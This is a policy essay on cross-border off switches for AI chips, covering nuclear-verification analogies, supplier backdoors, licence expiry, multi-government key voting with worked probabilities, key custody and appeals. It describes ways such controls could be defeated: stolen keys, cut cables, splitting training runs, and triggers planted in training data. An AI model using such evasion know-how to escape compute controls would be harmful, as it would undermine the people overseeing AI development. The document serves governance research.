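Nuclear inspectors have had a similar problem with radiation detectors. The inspecting country worries that the host has rigged the detector to give the reading the host wants, while the host worries that the detector will secretly record details of its weapons.

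Under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron detectors that could tell one type of missile from another. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that trained experts can independently check such physical measurements against an objective standard, and argues that AI systems have no equivalent.

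Later researchers tried to build detectors that both sides could trust. From 2007, British and Norwegian specialists jointly designed an information barrier, a device that encloses a detector and shows only whether an object passes an agreed test, so the host's secrets stay hidden. Because both teams worked on the design, neither had to rely on the other's claims about what the device contained. The two countries were allies running a research project, so their success doesn't show that rivals would cooperate as well.

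Joint design doesn't stop someone from tampering with a finished unit, but random selection deals with that. Suppose the two sides build ten identical detectors. They draw lots to choose one for the inspection and four for the inspecting country to take apart. A cheat succeeds only if the detector in use is rigged and the four dismantled ones are all clean. The cheat's best strategy is to rig two of the ten. Few governments would accept the odds, because this gives an 11 per cent chance of success and a 67 per cent chance that a rigged detector turns up among the four.

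These figures assume that an expert who dismantles a rigged detector will notice the rigging. That is plausible for a detector, which can be slow and use simple, old components, but much less plausible for an AI chip, because a buyer wants the fastest one available. Rigging all ten detectors would guarantee discovery, but a supplier of AI chips is safest putting the same well-hidden circuit in every chip.

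Baker (2023) is more hopeful, concluding in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has managed. He calls for, among other preparations, a secure and affordable way to check hardware that inspectors can reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that this is still a long way off. It describes the security features of current and next-generation AI chips as unlikely to be robust, and lists untrusted designers and manufacturers among the unsolved problems, especially for an agreement between the United States and China.

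### What a chip buyer can do

A buyer that can't get proof can still protect itself against particular kinds of off switch:

| Remedy | Main cost | Fear it reduces | Fear it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source review | Years of work by scarce specialists; the supplier reveals its secrets | An off switch in the code reviewed | One in the circuits, or a flaw that reviewers miss |
| Firmware that the buyer must countersign | Changes to the chip; slower security fixes | An update that adds an off switch | One present at delivery |
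| Isolation from outside networks | No online customers; staff carry in data and updates | A shutdown command from abroad | A timer or other internal trigger |
| Independent teardown | Destroyed chips; expensive equipment; a trusted reference | Tampering in the factory or in transit | A feature of the official design |
| Open or jointly made chips | Years of cooperation; much slower chips | A secret decision by one supplier | Compromised design tools, or a flaw that everyone misses |

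Countersigning probably offers the most protection for its cost. The chip would accept new firmware only if both the maker and the buyer had signed it, so the buyer could hold back an update until its own experts had read it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions a more drastic version, in which the maker's key stops working and a verifier chosen by the parties approves firmware instead.

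The buyer would need a capable review team. HCSEC's experience suggests that a few dozen people would struggle if the supplier issued large, frequent patches. The US government might object too, because a buyer that can refuse firmware can also refuse a location check.

Countersigning also relies on the distrusted supplier, which designed the chip that enforces the rule. The chip could contain a second, secret key that overrides the buyer's. Outsiders may also find a way round the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component in 2020, and that researchers in 2024 found 55 vulnerabilities in the features that Intel and AMD use to protect confidential data and verify their hardware. It adds that Nvidia had no programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Setting one up would be a cheap way for the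 company to support its denial that its chips have backdoors, though accidental flaws are easier to find than a feature that the designer deliberately hid.

Open designs would remove more of the suspicion, but with much greater drawbacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a data centre that rival states could all trust. Those states would need to be confident that none of the many companies in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had added a vulnerability. Open-source processors exist, but they are far slower than the best AI hardware, and the work might take years of collaboration. A state that chose such chips today would give up most of the computing power it was trying to protect.

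A cheaper option is to keep the fast, untrusted chips and surround them with simple equipment that the buyer can check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly recommends separating AI hardware from verification hardware, so that each can suit its own purpose. A chip buyer could apply this idea by using a small, slow device to control everything entering and leaving the data centre. The device could follow an open design, and the buyer could dismantle randomly chosen units, as with the nuclear detectors.

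That device and countersigned firmware would make it hard for a foreign government to send the chips a command or add a new function. A switch already built into the chips would remain, but it would be hard to activate at a chosen time. A determined designer might publish a trigger on the internet and hope that the data centre later brought it in with its training data. The trigger would have to survive any processing the operator did first, and the designer could not know whether it had arrived.

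## What kind of cross-border off switch could a distrustful state accept?

A distrustful state would most readily accept an off switch that it operates itself, with other states checking that its chips are off. It might accept a switch shared among several governments if the switch could stop only very large training runs and its rivals did not together hold enough keys to use it. It would have little reason to accept a switch held by one foreign government, except on chips that it needed badly but whose loss it could withstand.

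No state is known to have run such a system, so these are judgements about designs on paper. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades of readiness, and notes that no prototype exists. Most of the designs come from people worried about AI safety. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes what governments would need in order to jointly halt dangerous AI work, and suggests that they prepare it in advance.

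### Four arrangements

A key holder can fail either by stopping chips that ought to keep running or by blocking a justified halt.

| Arrangement | Who can misuse it | Who can block a justified halt | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foreign key holder | The key holder | The key holder | Licences lapse and the owner's chips stop |
| Two states, each with a switch over the other's chips | Either state, at the risk of retaliation | Either state, by continuing to sign for the other | Licences lapse on both sides |
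| Several key holders, of whom a set number must agree | Any group that reaches the number | Enough holders to keep renewing the licences | The chips may survive one holder's silence, but not the loss of the data centre's own link |
| Each state operates its own switch and others verify | A government, against its own companies | The government that controls the chips | The chips stay on or off, but other states lose their remote readings |

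In the table, any off switch held by a foreigner is assumed to be an operating licence that expires unless renewed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because a chip's owner could block a shutdown command.

### One foreign key holder

If one foreign government issues all the licences, it can stop the owner's chips for any reason. It can also keep licensing a reckless project because an ally runs it. Foster's planned bill would probably put the US government in this position.

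*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the "pause button" that Ansari reviewed, proposes that a national regulator or a treaty body issue the licences. Renewal could be automatic in normal times, but the authority could refuse it if a chip had moved to a prohibited country, was linked to a banned user, or fell under new export controls. A Chinese company could fail all these tests without doing anything dangerous. If the regulator were American, the company would find it hard to tell the pause button from an export ban.

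### Two states with switches over each other

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival blocs could each have the power to disable much of the other's AI computing. They don't expect either side to use it regularly. Its purpose would be to give a state that is behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

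Each state's main protection would be the threat of retaliation, which would be unusually easy to carry out. A state whose data centres had all been shut off could still choose to sign or withhold its attacker's licences, since signing takes only an ordinary computer. The attacker could not prevent this by destroying the victim's keys, because its own chips need licences signed with those keys.

Stealing the keys would be much more useful, because the thief could sign licences for its own chips and refuse to sign any for its rival's. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, in which a state secretly breaks the lock on its own chips and withholds its signature from everyone else. The other side would lose its computing and be unable to shut down the first state's chips in return, so it would be worse off than if neither state had agreed to locks.

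The threat also has to be roughly equal for both sides. A state that runs ten times as many AI chips as its rival has more to lose if both stop signing, while a state that can make good replacements has less to lose. China and the United States differ in both respects, and the balance would shift as Chinese chips improved.

The two states would also depend on the link between them. If it failed during a crisis, licences would begin to expire in both countries, and each government might interpret the other's silence as an attack.

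### Several states sharing a switch

Several governments could each hold a key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes licences that any one of a set of governments could sign, and stricter versions that need signatures from a majority or all of them.

Governments sign to keep the chips running, so they stop them by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough to renew a licence, the chips stop only when every government refuses, but if all must sign, any single government can stop them. In general, if m of the n key holders must agree to a halt, a renewal needs n − m + 1 signatures.

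Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips accept a licence from any one of several major states, to protect against abuse. A distrustful state would like this rule if it held one of the keys for issuing licences, since it could always renew those of its own chips. But every other key holder could do the same, so the switch could stop chips only in countries without a key, unless a key holder agreed to stop its own.

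Under a majority rule, the switch could stop a major state's chips, but rivals could also combine against that state. Aarne and Petrie discuss the same problem for a related system, in which states vote on new rules for the chips. They expect major states to insist on a veto, but think a state might accept majority voting if it was unsure enough whether it would be the one outvoted. Smaller states could hold a key jointly, which would give them some influence without adding dozens of key holders.

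### An illustration with three key holders

Suppose, purely for illustration, that three governments hold keys and decide independently. Each has a 5 per cent chance of favouring a shutdown when there is no emergency and a 90 per cent chance of favouring one during an emergency.

If one government is enough to stop the chips, a wrongful shutdown happens unless all three get it right:

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent

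If two must agree, either exactly two of them make the mistake or all three do:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7 per cent

If all three governments must agree, the chance is 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent. Replacing 5 per cent with 90 per cent gives the chance that the shutdown succeeds in an emergency. The last two columns assume that two of the governments are allies that always vote the same way.

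| Governments that must agree to a halt | Wrongful shutdown, all independent | Success in an emergency, all independent | Wrongful shutdown, two allied | Success in an emergency, two allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14.3% | 99.9% | 9.8% | 99.0% |
| Two | 0.7% | 97.2% | 5.0% | 90.0% |
| Three | About 0.01% | 72.9% | 0.25% | 81.0% |

If the three governments are independent of one another, requiring two of them to agree to a shutdown looks much the best option. Wrongful shutdowns would be about a twentieth as frequent as when one government is enough, and the switch would still work in 97 per cent of emergencies. If all three had to agree, it would fail in more than a quarter of emergencies, because the government least worried about AI would in effect decide.

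The alliance removes most of this advantage. The two allies can stop the chips whenever they like, and the third government's vote never changes the outcome. The chance of a wrongful shutdown rises about sevenfold, to the same level as with one key holder. If the allies copied each other only half the time and otherwise decided independently, the chance would be 2.9 per cent. If China were offered a switch shared with the United States and Britain, its officials would therefore be right to count the three governments as two key holders at most.

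Governments that aren't allied can also make the same mistake. All three might rely on one faulty intelligence report, or on the same company's account of what its model can do. The 5 per cent also covers only honest errors. If two governments would gain from disabling a rival's chips, the chance that they vote to do so could be far higher.

False alarms can also recur. Over ten false alarms, with independent votes, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be 79 per cent if one government could order it, 7 per cent if two had to agree, and 0.1 per cent if all three had to.

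### Silence and cut cables

With a lapsing licence, a key holder that doesn't answer, perhaps because its signing office has lost power or its government has fallen, has in effect voted to stop the chips. Suppose each of the three governments also has a 2 per cent chance of failing to answer in time. If two refusals stop the chips, the chance of a wrongful shutdown roughly doubles, from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent.

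A cut cable at the data centre is much worse, because it blocks every signature. The effect is the same as if every key holder had voted to stop, so adding more key holders doesn't help.

If a key holder's silence past a deadline counted as consent to keep the chips running, their owner could defeat the switch by unplugging a cable, because a chip can't distinguish silence from a refusal that the owner has intercepted. Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions about shared control.

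*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, for the operator to restore contact. In an emergency, the operator could receive licences by satellite or on a storage device. Renewing early would give more protection. If each licence lasts 30 days and the operator renews every 10, the operator will always have at least 20 days left when a cable fails, but a deliberate shutdown will also take at least 20 days.

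Long licences may not protect against a power cut. In the same design, thousands of small security circuits spread across each chip check for permission separately, so an attacker would have to defeat most of them. Each circuit's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power. After a restart, each circuit generates a new random number, and the operator needs a licence issued for that number. A data centre that lost its power and its outside connections together would stay off until someone carried the numbers out and the licences back. A state that expected an attack on its electricity supply would probably insist on memory that keeps the allowance without power, even though it might be easier to tamper with.

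### National switches that other states verify

A state can avoid foreign key holders by keeping control of its own chips and letting others check what it does with them. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes such an agreement. Each government would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all but its smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. It would also track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites. Other states would verify compliance.

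*Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on AI, would require owners to power off their chips when monitoring isn't good enough to rule out prohibited work, and inspectors would continually verify that the chips stayed off. Inspectors can check this much more easily than they can check how working chips are used, because a data centre that is off draws little electricity and gives off little heat. A running data centre might be training a prohibited model or simulating the climate, and Ansari notes that its power consumption alone would not show which. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes the general point that the verification states need depends on how they enforce an agreement.

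A government can misuse a national switch against its own companies, but most governments can already order a data centre to close. The bigger weakness is that a government can refuse to switch its chips off. Other states can then respond only by means other than the switch, such as imposing sanctions or restarting their own prohibited work.

A government might also claim that some of its chips were lost. For this case, Aarne and Petrie suggest adding operating licences. The government would issue the licences itself and prove to other states that it had issued none for the missing chips. Proving this is harder than proving that it did issue a licence, which it can do by showing the licence.

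Aarne and Petrie used a simple model to ask whether states would keep such agreements. They set the value of a working agreement at 1 and the value of losing an AI race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. A state has no reason to cheat if:

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

Suppose the value of winning the race (W) is 1.5 and the chance that the race ends in catastrophe (c) is 10 per cent. Cheating is then worthwhile only if a state that cheats first has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning (p). Aarne and Petrie think fast detection would probably keep p below this level.

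They conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one that locked the chips. If inspectors caught a state cheating, the others could respond at once by using their own chips freely. With locked chips, a state that got around the lock could build up a longer lead while its rivals struggled to unlock theirs. But an agreement without locks could also collapse very suddenly, because every state would still have unrestricted chips ready for a race.

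The result depends heavily on W, the value of winning, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If W is 2 instead of 1.5, a state does better by cheating once p exceeds 56 per cent. Governments would have to guess W, and those that most needed restraining would probably guess high.

### Large training runs or the whole chip

A distrustful state should care about what the switch stops as well as who controls it. If the switch stops only very large training runs, a wrongful shutdown delays a new model. If it stops whole chips, a wrongful shutdown could also disable systems that hospitals and banks already use.

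*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* allows for both versions. The narrower one requires a licence only for risky work such as very large training runs. When a licence for general use has expired, the chip could still allow a basic set of activities, including any work on a small group of chips and running models that authorities had approved as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare these guaranteed uses to a bill of rights. The uses would be technically difficult to define, and nobody could reliably fix a loophole later, because the owner would have no obligation to install the correction.

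*The Closing Window* similarly proposes letting people keep using existing AI systems. But under its proposal, the agreement would also have to monitor small groups of chips if they could run catastrophically dangerous models, so a switch that at first covered only large training runs might later have to cover those chips too.

Slowing a chip down may be no gentler than switching it off. Ansari describes a version of offline licensing in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1 per cent of its normal performance, so a job that used to take a day would take more than three months.

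Proposals also disagree about what counts as a very large training run. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set amount of computation. The limit is 10²⁴ operations in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak, a thousand chips would reach the lowest limit in 29 days. Reaching the highest limit in the same time would take a million chips, so a switch set at that level would affect only a handful of companies.

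A distrustful state could more easily accept a switch that stops only large training runs, but such a switch is harder to build. Each chip handles only its own part of a run, so a developer could split the work into pieces that each stay below the limit. To prevent this, the flexible guarantee design would attach a secure processor to each chip, which would pass on signed records of the computation so far. A developer might still train several smaller models separately and combine them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that tamper-proof limits on training would need several years of research, far longer than a cruder firmware licence that stops the whole chip. Governments in a hurry would therefore be tempted to start with the licence.

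A narrow switch also requires inspecting the work more closely. Under the most detailed scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a regulator would approve each workload before it ran. A foreign regulator would learn a great deal about the owner's research and have many chances to delay it. Encrypted records could hide some of the details, but the owner would have to trust the secure processor that produced them.

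The key holders could apply a different voting rule to each scope of shutdown. For example, two of three governments might be able to pause large training runs, while stopping whole chips would need all three. A mistake by two governments would then do limited damage, and they could still respond quickly to the kind of emergency the agreement's designers fear most.

### Custody of the keys

The voting rule also determines how many keys an attacker must steal or destroy. If a renewal needs two signatures out of three, a thief must steal two keys to keep prohibited chips running, and a saboteur must destroy two to stop every chip. If a renewal needs all three signatures, the thief must steal all three keys, but the saboteur has to destroy only one.

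Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in different places, and storing and using the keys in tamper-resistant devices. Backups make the keys harder to destroy but give thieves more places to steal them from. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock every chip.

Each government should probably keep its key on its own territory. Storing all three keys at an international headquarters would be simpler, but the host country could seize them in a crisis and become the only key holder.

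Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the chip's circuitry so that no one can change them. This would protect an owner against a secretly added key holder, but it would make a bad choice of key holder hard to undo. If a government left the agreement or had its key stolen, existing chips would keep accepting its signature until their owners retired them.

A key holder might also sign in secret. Aarne and Petrie worry that a government could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly signing an extension of the old ones for a few of its own data centres. They suggest keeping each key inside a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign anything that conflicts with an earlier signature. They leave the details to further research.

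### Notice and appeal

Petrie deliberately leaves open how key holders should decide whether to authorise a chip. An owner would want to know in advance on what grounds they could refuse, and to receive written reasons for any refusal before its licence ran out.

A long notice period could defeat the purpose of the switch. In the example above, a developer with a thousand chips could reach the lowest training limit in 29 days, so 30 days' notice would let it finish. The agreement could instead allow an immediate pause in large training runs but require notice before anyone stopped ordinary work. Owners would still lose money from a wrongful pause, but they could keep serving their customers while they challenged it.

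Ordinary courts would be of little use. The Delhi High Court could order SAP to restore Nayara Energy's services, but it could not force a foreign government to sign a licence. Courts are also slow. After a 14-month wait like Nayara's, many AI chips would have lost much of their value.

An appeal panel would need its own key to enforce its instructions. The key might renew a licence once, for a short period and only for ordinary work, while the panel heard the case. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar arrangement for updating the chips' rules, in which all the major states would have to approve a new rule, but a smaller number could extend the current ones if negotiations failed. This would stop one state from threatening everyone's use of the chips by withholding its approval.

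The panel would also need to see evidence, but a government that acted on secret intelligence might refuse to share it with judges from a rival state. If the panel always ruled for the owner in such cases, key holders could never act on secret information, and if it always ruled for the government, the appeal would be worthless. A workable compromise might be to let the government act first and require it to produce evidence within a few days, because a short pause in training does fairly little harm.

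### Which chips the switch would reach

A switch works only on chips that contain it. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the necessary hardware, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Most chips sold before then would lack it, though some might receive a weaker version through firmware.

A state that disliked the switch could stop buying chips that contained one. Suppose its data centres replace a fifth of their chips each year and it buys only domestic chips from now on. The foreign switch would reach 40 per cent of its chips after three years and none after five. Disabling 40 per cent might not prevent a prohibited training run. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a developer could reach it in a month with only about a thousand chips without the switch. A limit of 10²⁷ is easier to enforce with partial coverage,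 because few developers could find a million such chips.

Using the switch as leverage would speed up this exit. A commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on the Nvidia scandal argues that the United States would gain leverage by giving Chinese developers some access through providers that could switch the system off in an emergency. That may be true for a while, but a buyer that expects Washington to use such leverage has good reason to seek alternatives, and China was already replacing foreign chips before anyone offered it a switch. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI.

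The same objection applies to the mutual switches that Aarne and Petrie describe. They expect weaker states to use the switches as leverage over the leading state, but that state would probably find it easiest to leave, because it would have the best chance of making its own chips. Aarne and Petrie reply that it would leave gradually, giving the others time to react. They add that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that an agreement could deliberately preserve this. A distrustful state is unlikely to welcome that, because it would have to keep depending on the countries it distrusts.

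Participants could preserve coverage by requiring the lock on every new AI chip, including their own, and by monitoring the factories as *The Closing Window* proposes. China would then have to require the lock in Huawei's chips, and the United States would have to require it in the chips Nvidia sells domestically. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, exempts chips inside the United States from its much milder requirements.
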